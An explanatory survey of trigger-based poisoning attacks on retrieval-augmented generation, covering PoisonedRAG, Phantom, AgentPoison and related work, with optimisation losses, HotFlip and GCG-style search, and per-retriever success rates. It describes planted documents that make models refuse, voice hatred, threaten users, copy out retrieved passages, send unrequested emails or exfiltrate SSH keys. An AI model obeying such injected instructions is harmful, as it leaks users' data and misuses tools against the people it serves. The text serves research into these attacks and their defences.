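# Trigger design in poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

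## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what a trigger does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, so it cannot report this morning's share price or a company's internal travel rules, and it tends to make up plausible answers instead. Retrieval fixes much of this, and web search products, coding tools and office assistants now use it.

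Retrieval also lets anyone who can write to the documents add text to the model's input. A person who edits a Wikipedia page, or emails a mailbox that an assistant searches, has put text where the model may read it. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberate exploitation of this access. In a triggered attack, the planted text has no effect until someone's query contains a particular word, phrase or topic. Everyone else gets ordinary answers, so the attack can go unnoticed for a long time.

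### From query to answer

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, break the process into eight steps, which are easiest to follow with a single query. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how to submit a travel reimbursement. An encoder turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text in such a way that similar texts lie close together. The system has already done the same to its knowledge base, the collection of documents it searches: it has cut them into passages and stored an embedding for each. The retriever, the component that picks the passages, now compares the query with all of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

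sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two embeddings. (Some retrievers use the plain dot product u · v.) The retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the top k. Researchers commonly set k to 5.

Security depends largely on that cut-off, because a passage ranked sixth or lower has no influence on the answer. One standard test collection, taken from Wikipedia for the Natural Questions benchmark, contains 2,681,468 passages, of which only five are retrieved for a given question.

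The system then joins the question and the five passages into one prompt, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer. Because the passages and the question arrive as a single text, the generator can follow a sentence in a passage that reads like an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection.

If the system has tools, its output can be a call to an outside function that sends an email or runs a script, instead of an answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes such an agent as a loop. At each step the agent retrieves documents, stored memories or candidate tools, combines them with the latest tool result, acts, and may write a new memory that later steps can retrieve. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted a single email in a mailbox and had a user ask for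 a summary of a routine topic. In about 80 percent of trials, the agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to remote machines.

### PoisonedRAG: an attack without a trigger

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the standard point of comparison for poisoning attacks, does not use a trigger. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer in advance. In the paper's running example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. The attacker then plants a few texts. The retriever must rank them in the top k for that question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must give the false answer once it reads them (the generation condition).

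These conditions can conflict, so Zou and colleagues build each text from two parts. One part makes the text resemble the question, and the other, written by a language model, argues for the false answer in fluent prose. In the black-box version, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, the first part is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and uses them to raise the similarity score.

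With five planted texts per question, the black-box version produced the false answer for 97 percent of 100 target questions from Natural Questions. It did so for 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS MARCO, two other collections. Among 1,000 questions outside the target set, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3 percent in the black-box version and 0.9 percent in the white-box version.

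The 97 percent deserves some caution because the attacker planted five texts and the generator received five passages, so it often saw only the false story. When Zou and colleagues gave the generator 50 passages, success on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent, which is still high given that the planted texts made up a tenth of the evidence. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the black-box attack on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, and it succeeded 74 percent of the time. That fell to 8 percent when rival attackers targeted the same questions with different false answers.

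The more basic limit for an attacker is that PoisonedRAG targets each question individually, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask and create separate texts for each question.

### What a trigger changes

A trigger replaces the list of questions with a rule. Arzanipour and colleagues define it with a set of trigger tokens T = {t₁, …, tₘ} inside the space Q of all possible queries. The triggering queries are

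Q_T = {q ∈ Q : some t ∈ T occurs in q}.

The attack activates when a query is in Q_T; otherwise, retrieval and generation proceed as normal. The definition uses tokens, but it works in essentially the same way if the test is whether the query is about a certain topic or fits a pattern.

One detail of the definition is odd. It has the attacker craft a document whose embedding lies as close as possible to the incoming query, and then insert it. Read literally, this asks the attacker to write the document after seeing the query. Real attackers have to write it beforehand, for queries they have never seen, and that is where most of the difficulty lies. Let s(q) be the score of the k-th best clean passage for query q. Leaving ties aside, a poisoned document p needs

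sim(p, q) > s(q) for every q in Q_T, and sim(p, q) < s(q) for every other q.

So the document has to be retrieved whenever the query contains the trigger, whatever else the query is about, and not be retrieved when the trigger is missing. PoisonedRAG only needs its documents to be retrieved for one known question at a time.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, state the same pair of demands at the level of what an agent does. Write q ⊕ t for a query with the trigger t added. The attacker wants to maximise both

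P[action on q ⊕ t = malicious action] and P[action on q = normal action],

over the queries users ordinarily send. The second term separates a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only with the trigger, from plain sabotage. An attack that wrecks every answer would do very well on the first term, and an administrator would find it by lunchtime.

### Where the trigger takes hold, and how it gets into a query

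The trigger can act through a planted document, a tampered retriever or a tampered generator. Planting a document, as in the inequalities above, requires the least from the attacker, who only has to add text to the knowledge base without altering any model. To tamper with the retriever, the attacker trains the encoder to place triggered queries close to chosen passages, and then has to get the victim to install it. A tampered generator has been fine-tuned to behave differently when the trigger appears, and Tran and colleagues note that this trigger may be in a retrieved passage as well as in the query. They class planted documents as test-time attacks and tampered models as training-time attacks. Deleting the poisoned document ends a test-time attack but does not repair a tampered model.

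The trigger can come from the victim, the attacker or other content. The victim may type it unprompted if it is an ordinary word or name, and *Phantom* (2024) uses everyday words as triggers. The attacker does not have to deliver such a trigger, but cannot change where the word falls in the embedding space. An attacker with an account on the system may instead type the trigger, for example to extract other people's documents. The trigger may also be in other content. Tran and colleagues describe two attacks that hide it in an instruction prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to handle a request.

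Chang and colleagues object to experiments that require the user's query to contain optimised tokens. They argue that this blurs the line between attacking a system through its documents and attacking it through its input. The objection is fair for inserted triggers, which the attacker builds, when the experiment relies on innocent users typing a phrase they would never type. It is weaker when the attacker is the user or when a shared prompt contains the trigger.

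The field's terminology can be misleading. Chang and colleagues use "trigger fragment" for the part of their planted document that gets it retrieved, and their attack needs nothing special in the query.

### Success is a chain

A poisoned document does harm only if two things happen in order: the retriever returns it, and the generator then does what its payload (the part meant to change the model's behaviour) asks. The probabilities multiply:

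P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(obeys, given retrieved).

If the retriever returns the poisoned document for 90 percent of triggered queries and the generator produces the attacker's intended output in 60 percent of those cases, the attack succeeds on 54 percent of triggered queries (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 60 percent, while a payload that always worked once retrieved would raise it to 90 percent. In this case, an attacker would work on the payload and a defender should worry about the generator.

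Experiments show that either link, retrieval or generation, can fail on its own. Zou and colleagues tested rival methods on Natural Questions. One planted texts that only repeated the target question. The retriever returned them every time, but the attack succeeded on 3 percent of questions. Another optimised its text to steer the generator and ignored retrieval. The retriever never returned that text, and the attack succeeded on 2 percent of questions. Chang and colleagues found the same weakness across 11 standard collections, where malicious text not optimised for retrieval never reached the generator under natural queries. For AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues report 82 percent retrieval success and 63 percent end-to-end success. Because both figures are averages, they give only a rough estimate of 77 percent success for the generation link once retrieval has succeeded.

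That 2 percent is curious, since a document nobody retrieves cannot persuade anyone. The likely explanation is that models sometimes give the attacker's answer for reasons of their own, and the full formula therefore has a second term:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(target output, given retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(target output, given not retrieved).

The extra term is negligible when the target is an odd false answer, but it may matter when the payload makes the model refuse to answer, because models sometimes refuse without an attack. To account for this, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, also run each query on the clean knowledge base and call a target answer newly induced only if the clean run did not produce it.

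Papers use the same name for success at different steps of an attack, so their headline figures are easy to misread. An attack might have a 0.9 probability of getting its document retrieved and a 0.6 probability of working once the document is in the model's context. Under the general definition of poisoning that Arzanipour and colleagues give, retrieval alone counts as success, so this attack would score 90 percent. It would score 60 percent in a test that places the document directly in the context, as many prompt-injection studies do, and 54 percent in an end-to-end test.

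Other definitions do not fit on this scale. *RAGuard* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a poisoned document outranks the correct one and also misleads the generator. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which studies agents with persistent memory, uses "attack success" to mean only that the malicious instruction was written into memory. Its "retrieval success" is the share of those cases in which the agent's later behaviour reflects the instruction. That figure is not comparable with AgentPoison's 82 percent, which measures whether poisoned entries are retrieved, not whether the agent acts on them.

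Measured success also depends on how a study decides whether an answer counts. Zou and colleagues check whether the false answer appears anywhere in the output, and on their data this came close to human judgement (97 against 98 percent for one model, 97 against 92 for another). Dahal and Xiong found a much larger gap in 100 outputs from an undefended system with one PoisonedRAG text per question. String matching counted 60 successes, while a language model that judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim counted 35, with 9 more uncertain. The two results are probably compatible, because a generator given one planted text among five also receives the true account and may mention the false one only to question it, whereas five planted texts leave it little evidence against the false claim.

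### Four kinds of stealthiness

"Stealthy" is about as ambiguous as "successful". An attack can be stealthy in four different respects, and it can be well hidden in one but obvious in another.

A query containing a trigger may still read normally. This requires no extra work when the trigger is natural, but an inserted trigger has to be designed to fit the query. Chen and colleagues therefore make the fluency of the triggered query a constraint in AgentPoison's optimisation.

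The document may read normally, but Tran and colleagues see a persistent drawback in optimising text for retrieval, which often makes it unnatural enough for human readers or filters to spot. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) tries to measure this by scoring each sentence of a planted document on five signs of poisoning, such as unnatural repetition of the question's words. The most heavily weighted sign, at 45 points, is naming the attacker's target outright. The weights are a judgement call, but reporting visibility alongside success is a good idea.

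The system may respond normally to clean queries, which don't contain the trigger. This is the second half of the formal definition, and researchers usually measure it by how much performance drops. For AgentPoison, the drop was below 1 percent.

Whether a user notices the harmful output depends more on the payload than on the trigger. A user sees a refusal at once but may miss a slanted opinion. A user who receives a good summary may also not notice context leakage, where the output reveals retrieved passages or stored data to the wrong person, or tool misuse, where the agent makes a call nobody asked for.

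### Filters, rephrasing and safety training

Perplexity filters go after garbled text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text x₁ … xₙ is to a language model,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

and the filter rejects whatever scores above a threshold. It suits strings that an optimiser has assembled token by token, and has much less to go on when a planted text is fluent prose, as Zou and colleagues found with PoisonedRAG.

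Query rephrasing uses a language model to reword the question before retrieval. This is meant to weaken documents tuned to one exact wording and inserted triggers that depend on their exact tokens. It does not remove a brand name used as a trigger, because a faithful rewording has to keep the name.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model's behaviour. This training hinders payloads that ask for something recognisably harmful, so an attacker who wants to use them needs a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its training forbids. It offers less protection against a payload that looks like an ordinary request. Tran and colleagues also cite work in which adding retrieval lowered refusal rates even when the retrieved documents were accurate.

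## Ordinary words as triggers: how Phantom controls retrieval

Phantom, an attack that Harsh Chaudhari, Giorgio Severi and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to meet both retrieval conditions with a single planted document. The attacker picks an everyday word or name, such as Netflix, Xbox or LeBron James, and wants the retriever to return the document for every query that contains that word or name and for no other query.

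One part of the document gets it retrieved and another part instructs the generator. Chaudhari and colleagues build these parts in separate stages. The first stage involves only the retriever and largely determines which words can be triggers.

### Why repeating the word fails

The cheap approach would be to write the trigger word over and over. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this with Xbox, Netflix and LeBron James, and the documents never reached the top five for any of them, a retrieval failure rate of 100 percent. (The failure rate is the share of triggered queries for which the retriever does not return the poisoned document, so it is 100 percent minus the retrieval success rate.)

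In the PoisonedRAG experiments, texts that only repeated the target question were retrieved every time because the query was that same question. A query that contains the word Xbox, however, might be about battery life, refunds or a release date, and its embedding reflects that topic as well as the word. If the query is about refunds, passages about Xbox refunds already in the collection match it better than a text that repeats "Xbox" fifty times.

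Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested an intermediate case. They filled a passage with sample queries about a concept such as Harry Potter, then checked whether retrievers returned it for other queries about the same concept. This failed too, except on Contriever, which is unusually easy to fool. Chaudhari and colleagues used Contriever in most of their experiments.

### The loss and the search

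Phantom therefore has to optimise its text. The attacker collects n ordinary queries q₁, …, qₙ, adds the trigger t to each, and looks for a document p with a low value of

L(p) = (1/n) Σ sim(qᵢ, p) − (1/n) Σ sim(qᵢ ⊕ t, p).

The first term is the document's average similarity to the clean queries, and the second is its average similarity to the same queries with the trigger added. Each query appears in both terms, so its subject matter largely cancels, leaving the difference the trigger makes.

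For retrievers that score with a plain dot product, as Contriever does, the formula gets simpler. Let c be the average embedding of the clean queries, m the average embedding of the triggered ones, and E(p) the embedding of the document. Then

L(p) = (c − m) · E(p).

The individual queries no longer appear in the loss. For a document embedding of a given length, the loss is lowest when the embedding points along m − c, the direction in which the trigger moves queries on average.

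Finding that direction is easy, but finding a text whose embedding points that way is harder, because text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) and cannot be adjusted by small amounts. Phantom uses HotFlip, a method that Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018 for attacking text classifiers. HotFlip starts from arbitrary text and picks one token. It uses the gradient of the loss at that position to quickly estimate how much swapping in each token from the vocabulary would lower the loss. Because this estimate is only a linear approximation, the method then computes the true loss for the most promising candidates and keeps the best swap if it lowers the loss. Then it moves to another position.

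*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) shows roughly how long HotFlip takes to run. Li and colleagues re-ran an earlier attack by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, which uses HotFlip without a trigger to write passages that are retrieved for as many queries as possible. Each 50-token passage took up to 5,000 swap steps, with 100 candidates per step, and about four hours on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes by replacing the queries in each batch with their average embedding, which relies on the same simplification as above.

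### Why some words cannot serve

The attacker does not control the retriever, so if a word barely moves the query embedding, no amount of searching will help. To make this precise, Chaudhari and colleagues start from the condition in the previous section, that the document must beat the cut-off s(q) for every triggered query and miss it for every clean one. They then replace the varying cut-off with a fixed threshold τ. A trigger is viable if some document embedding v satisfies

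E(q) · v > τ for every triggered query, and E(q) · v < τ for every clean query.

Geometrically, this requires a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions) with all the triggered queries on one side and all the clean queries on the other.

Suppose three clean queries have embeddings (1, 0.1), (0.9, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and the threshold is 0.5. A strong trigger shifts each embedding by (−0.1, 0.7), and a weak one by (0, 0.1). The attacker plants a document at (0, 1), so each query's score is its second coordinate.

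| Clean query | Score | With strong trigger | Score | With weak trigger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.8 | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.7 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.3 |

With the strong trigger, the retriever returns the document for all three triggered queries and none of the clean ones. The document's loss is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

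With the weak trigger, this document is retrieved for none of the triggered queries, and no other document can be retrieved for all of them without also being retrieved for a clean query. The second triggered query, (0.9, 0.1), is the exact average of the three clean queries, so its score for any document is the average of their scores. At least one clean query must therefore score as high or higher, and it will pass whenever the triggered query does, whatever the threshold.

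Partial success is still possible, so in practice viability is a matter of degree. A document at (0.4, 0.75) scores about 0.55 on the other two weakly triggered queries and less than 0.48 on every clean one, so it catches two out of three. The margin is thin, though, and would soon disappear with more queries scattered around these points.

The example also exposes a gap in the loss, which contains no threshold. If the attacker triples the document embedding to (0, 3), the loss improves from −0.7 to −2.1. But the clean query (0.8, 0.2) now scores 0.6, and the retriever returns the document when it should not. On a dot-product retriever, then, a lower loss can mean a worse trigger. (Cosine similarity ignores length, so the problem does not arise there in this form.)

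### The test on 198 words

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether separability predicts a trigger's success, using 198 words from the queries in MS MARCO, a large collection of real search questions. For each word, they first trained a linear classifier to distinguish 50 queries that contained the word from 50 that did not. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, including the many that later failed as triggers.

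That is less surprising than it sounds. Retrievers of this type typically use embeddings with 768 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to split 100 points in general position however they are labeled. A boundary that fits the sample is therefore nearly guaranteed, but it may not hold for new queries. The attack also needs an actual text whose embedding lies in the right place, and the classifier does not test for that.

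They switched to a cruder measure, the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups. The algebra above suggests why this should work. For a document embedding of length r, the lowest possible loss is −r‖m − c‖, so the distance between the averages limits how far apart the document can push the two sets of scores. (The fit isn't exact, because the test compares different queries with and without the word, and people who mention Netflix also ask about different things.)

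The distance predicted reasonably well whether a word would work as a trigger. Words with a very small distance mostly failed and words with a very large one mostly worked, but the distance was much less predictive in between. Calculating it requires only the query encoder and some sample queries, without an attack or a knowledge base, so a defender can also use it to find product names that are likely to work as triggers against a retriever.

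A word counted as "viable" if the attack succeeded more than once, a low threshold chosen because it split the 198 words about evenly into viable and non-viable. The main experiments used common brands and celebrities as triggers, so their success rates should not be read as rates for ordinary words.

### The price in length and readability

For names that do work as triggers, success depends heavily on how much text the attacker optimises. With Xbox as the trigger and Contriever as the retriever, the failure rate was 82.3 percent with 32 optimised tokens, 56 percent with 64, 4 percent with 128 and 0 percent with 256, though optimising 256 tokens took twice as long as optimising 128. Adding more search passes helped less. Going from four passes to eight cut the failure rate from 5.3 to 1.3 percent, and it stayed there at 16 and 32 passes.

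These small differences mean little and may be noise. In the main experiment on the same retriever, the failure rate for Xbox was 10.7 percent. The drop between 64 and 128 tokens is far too large to be noise.

Phantom's 128 optimised tokens are hard to hide because they are probably longer than a typical passage in the collection. Li and colleagues put the average MS MARCO passage at 56 words. The optimised text is also gibberish, since nothing in the loss rewards grammar or sense. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned documents, recreated Phantom's documents and others made with HotFlip, and describes the text as markedly unnatural. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes HotFlip's output in general the same way, and adds that perplexity filters catch it.

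The triggered query looks perfectly ordinary, but anyone who opens the document will see that something is wrong with it.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) tried to remove this weakness in *Adversarial Decoding*. A language model writes the text token by token, and the method keeps the continuations that score well on both readability and similarity to queries containing the trigger. The method also needs no gradients, so the attacker only needs to be able to submit texts to the retriever's encoder. The researchers tested ten trigger words with 20 queries each. On Contriever, a planted document reached the top five for 46 percent of triggered queries.

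This is well below Phantom's success rates of about 90 percent or more, but much of the gap may come from the length of the optimised text and not from the requirement that it be readable. Zhang and colleagues optimised only 30 tokens per document, and at 32 tokens Phantom's success rate for the trigger "Xbox" was less than 18 percent. However, Zhang and colleagues planted three documents per trigger where Phantom plants one, and their objective does not penalise similarity to clean queries, both of which made their attack easier.

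### Results by retriever

The attack rarely failed on Contriever, with failure rates ranging from 0 percent for Spotify to 10.7 percent for Xbox across the six names in the main experiments. Chaudhari and colleagues then tried three of the names on two other retrievers, Contriever-MS (Contriever with further training on MS MARCO) and DPR (from 2020).

| Retriever | Xbox | Netflix | LeBron James |
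|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 10.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Contriever-MS | 48% | 40% | 6.7% |
| DPR | 36.7% | 29.3% | 62% |

*Retrieval failure rates in Phantom; lower is better for the attacker.*

The attack worked less well on DPR, even though the attacker used 256 tokens against it. The ranking of the three triggers also changes with the retriever. LeBron James is by far the best on Contriever-MS and by far the worst on DPR. Whether a word is a good trigger therefore depends on the retriever, as one would expect, since each retriever has its own embedding space.

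Other work suggests that Contriever is an outlier. When Li and colleagues reran the untriggered attack, a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 80.1 percent of test questions from Natural Questions with Contriever as the retriever. The figure was 48.4 percent for Contriever-MS, 1 percent for ANCE, and zero for two versions of DPR. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is generally weaker against more recent and advanced retrievers, but age alone can't explain these results because DPR is older than Contriever.

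Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers, called Contriever abnormally vulnerable and unrepresentative of the rest, and offered some possible reasons. Dot-product retrievers were easier to attack, and successful passages had embeddings with unusually large norms, which raise their score on any query that points in roughly the same direction. Cosine retrievers were easier to attack if they placed all texts in a narrow part of the embedding space. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suspected that a retriever is weaker on kinds of queries it was not trained on. Phantom's results fit this last explanation, because Contriever was not trained on MS MARCO and Contriever-MS was. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational.

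### Transfer between retrievers and between collections

A document optimised for one retriever is of little use against another. When Chaudhari and colleagues took one made for Contriever and tested it on Contriever-MS, a close relative, it reached the top five for 16 percent of triggered queries. On DPR and ANCE it never did. Li and colleagues likewise found that HotFlip passages generalise poorly across retrievers, and Zhang and colleagues report the same for their readable documents, which they think could be the basis of a defence. (A document made for Contriever did get through in a demonstration on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, whose retriever is undisclosed, but a demonstration gives no rate.)

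When Chaudhari and colleagues moved a document optimised with MS MARCO queries to a different collection, Natural Questions, it reached the top five for 100 percent of the triggered queries. The encoder stays the same, so the trigger still shifts queries in much the same direction. Only the competing passages change, along with the score a document needs to reach the top five.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found something similar in a less controlled setting. They took ten passages crafted with MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter and inserted them at random positions in the first of the seven novels. They then loaded all seven into OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application, which determined how the text was split into chunks. The passages still reached the top three results for 65 percent of 20 new questions. Without the optimised text, the same malicious statement did so for 5 percent.

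Knowing which retriever the victim runs therefore helps an attacker much more than knowing what the victim's documents contain. Keeping the knowledge base secret offers little protection against this stage of the attack. Switching to a different retriever would probably disable documents already planted, but the victim would have to recompute every embedding.

### How far the results reach

Phantom assumes full access to the retriever's parameters because HotFlip needs them to compute gradients. Whether that is realistic depends on the system. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the same assumption by arguing that many products run retrievers anyone can download. They count more than 300 million downloads of one small model, MiniLM-L6, by February 2025, and note that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open. If a company uses a private or modified retriever, the attacker has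 to rely on transfer, and the best transfer result was 16 percent.

Most results rest on only 25 test queries per trigger, repeated over three runs. Spotify's zero failures in 75 trials could still occur with a true failure rate of about 4 percent, or more if the runs shared queries. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the test for three names with 75 queries per run, and the rates barely changed. For Xbox, failure rose from 10.7 to 12 percent. The small number of trigger words is a bigger concern than the number of queries, because the detailed results cover only a handful of famous names.

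A more serious gap is that the retrieval failure rate covers only triggered queries, so it doesn't test the claim that the document is retrieved only if the trigger is present. That might be a minor omission on most retrievers, but on Contriever one untriggered passage can reach the top 20 for four questions in five, so keeping the document out of the results for clean queries is harder than getting it retrieved. The loss does penalise similarity to clean queries, and in the Chat with RTX demonstration a query without the trigger word did not retrieve the document. This is somewhat reassuring, but a retrieval rate over a few thousand clean queries would be much better evidence that the document stays hidden.

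The retrievers are also dated. The closest to a retest on newer ones is Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, which uses a stronger relative of HotFlip. It targets queries about a concept, which in practice works much like a trigger word. With ten passages in a collection of 8.8 million, GASLITE reached the top ten for more than half of unseen queries about the concept on six of the nine retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three newer models. Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine, while Stella, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more robust.

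Zhang and colleagues also tested GTE-Qwen2, a newer model that was near the top of the public rankings at the time. Their readable documents ranked in its top five results for 23.5 percent of triggered queries, about half the rate on Contriever.

Unlike Phantom, both attacks plant several documents, and neither has a loss term that keeps those documents from being retrieved for clean queries. Their results make it likely that an attacker with full access could still get a document retrieved for a chosen name on a current retriever, though probably with more documents and a lower success rate than Phantom achieved on Contriever. No one has yet tested on these models whether a single document could do this and also stay out of the results for clean queries.

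## What the retrieved document makes the model do in Phantom

Once a Phantom document is among the five retrieved passages, the generator reads it along with the user's question and the four legitimate passages. The gibberish in the document was needed only to get it retrieved. The attack now depends on a plain-language command in the same document, which specifies how the generator should respond.

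Some models follow the command alone. For those that don't, Chaudhari and colleagues add a second optimised string that makes them more likely to comply. They find it by using the generator's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the probability of a compliant answer, and keeping the swaps that help. The search is a variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, but changes several tokens per step instead of one. It requires white-box access to the generator, which writing the command does not.

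The main experiments used four small open models as generators: Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from Google, Llama 3 8B from Meta, and the chatbot Vicuna-7B. Most figures again come from 75 trials.

### Five goals

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to make the model refuse to answer, express a hostile opinion about the trigger, insult or threaten the user, copy out the retrieved passages, or email them through a tool. The table covers every goal except copying, which they did not measure with a success rate.

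| Goal | Model | Command alone | With the extra string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | All four | 66.7–100% | Not needed |
| Biased opinion | Gemma-2B, Llama 3 8B | 80.0–96.0% | Not needed |
| Biased opinion | Vicuna-7B | 17.3–68.0% | 81.3–89.3% |
| Biased opinion | Gemma-7B | 40.0–50.7% | 82.7–84.0% |
| Insults | Vicuna-7B | 0% | 52.0% |
| Threats | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 28.0% |
| Sending an email | Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 64.0% |

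*Share of triggered queries on which Phantom reached its goal. Ranges cover three trigger names; single figures come from one name.*

Refusal was the easiest goal to achieve. Chaudhari and colleagues think this is because a model in a RAG system already tends to decline when it is unsure, and the command reinforces that tendency.

The two Gemma models refused about half of the queries even without an attack, which inflates the results. For the trigger "iPhone", the retriever returned the planted document for 90.7 percent of queries, but Gemma-2B refused 93.3 percent, so at least a couple of those refusals were not caused by the document.

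Spotify is the best trigger for measuring how much the attack adds, because the retriever always returned the poisoned document for it. The last column below is based on the assumption that any query refused without the attack would also be refused with it.

| Model | Refused without attack | Refused with attack | Share of otherwise answered queries now refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.0% | 100% | 100% |
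| Gemma-2B | 50.7% | 92.0% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 81.3% | 77% |
| Gemma-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 22% |

*Refusals for the trigger "Spotify" in Phantom; the last column is calculated from the other two.*

Gemma-7B therefore refused only seven more times in 75 trials under the attack, despite the 66.7 percent success rate, and that difference could be chance. The attack had a larger effect on that model with the other two names, raising refusals from 49.3 to 80 percent for iPhone and from 57.3 to 85.3 percent for Netflix.

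The biased-opinion figures don't have this problem, since no model produced statements of hatred for Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox without an instruction to do so. Adding the extra string, found by a search of 16 steps over 16 tokens, raised success by about 39 percentage points on average on both Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B. The biggest increase was for LeBron James on Vicuna-7B, from 17.3 to 81.3 percent.

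Chaudhari and colleagues sort the hostile answers produced by the biased-opinion attack into three groups. Some are full tirades, some express hatred and then decline to answer, and some express hatred and then answer the question properly. Llama 3 8B had the highest success rate of any model, 96 percent for LeBron James, but it tended to give answers of the third kind. In one, it said it hated him and then reported his four championships. A user who read that would probably think the software was broken and would be unlikely to think less of James. The success rate measures how often the model obeyed the command, so it is weak evidence that the attack would damage anyone's reputation.

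A command is harder for other passages to counteract than the false evidence that PoisonedRAG plants. PoisonedRAG used several texts per question and became less effective when the generator received many more passages. A single Phantom document among ten passages still made Gemma-2B give a biased opinion for 71 to 81 percent of queries, depending on the name. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the difference makes sense because a false claim competes with the true account in the other passages, while nothing in those passages contradicts an order to be rude about Xbox.

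### Threats, emails and leaked passages

Insults and threats were much harder to obtain, and neither model produced any from the command alone. Chaudhari and colleagues had to lengthen the string to 128 tokens and run 128 search steps, eight times as many of each as for the biased opinions, to get insults for 52 percent of queries and death threats for 28 percent. They judged the outputs by hand because the wording varied too much for automatic matching.

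Phantom adds that insults seemed easier to elicit than threats, as one would expect from safety training. This may be true, but the reported rates can't establish it because the insults came from Vicuna-7B and the threats from Llama 3 8B. The difference could be due entirely to the models.

For the email goal, the system prompt described a function for sending email, and Chaudhari and colleagues counted how often the model used it correctly when the user had not asked for an email. The trigger was Marilyn Monroe. The command alone worked in 41 of 75 trials, and adding the string raised that to 48, a gain again small enough to be chance. The result for the command alone is more worrying, because that attack required no access to the model. It may also understate how often the model tried to send an email, if some of the failures were attempts with a badly formed call.

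Leakage is harder to score, because a model can copy some of its context, or paraphrase it, or wrap it in other text. Chaudhari and colleagues compared each output with the retrieved passages in three ways:

- Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A low value means a close copy, but extra text around a perfect copy raises it.
- The longest copied string, in characters, picks up verbatim leaks even when the rest of the answer is different.
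- Embedding distance compares the meaning of the two texts, and so can pick up a paraphrase.

Vicuna leaked by far the most. Its outputs were closer to the context in both edit distance and embedding distance than those of Llama 3 and Gemma, and they often included long stretches of the passages verbatim.

None of these measures directly shows how often an attacker gets confidential information, which is what a company would want to know. Embedding distance is the weakest of the three, since a good answer is also close in meaning to the passages it came from. A long verbatim string is better evidence, but the copied text could be public, such as a press release.

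### Does safety training protect data?

On Llama 3 8B, the command alone produced an unrequested email 41 times out of 75 but never produced a threat in 75 attempts. That difference is far too large to be chance, and retrieval can't explain it, because the retriever returned the document almost every time in both tests.

The likely explanation is that safety training is less effective against requests that look ordinary. A death threat is objectionable whoever asks for it, but repeating text or sending an email is a routine task, and whether it does harm depends on who asked and who receives the result.

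One small model with one trigger per goal is limited evidence for this idea. Later work makes it possible to test the idea's two claims separately, that safety training does little against leaks and that it stops plainly harmful payloads.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used models' ability to follow instructions to extract stored text word for word. They picked 25 customised GPTs at random and got all of them to leak stored text with at most two queries each. With 100 queries, they recovered 41 percent of a 77,000-word book.

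Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They counted a query as a leak if the output reproduced more than half of at least one retrieved passage. Models that scored higher on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, leaked more often (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). This correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation between models unexplained, so leakage is not simply a by-product of capability.

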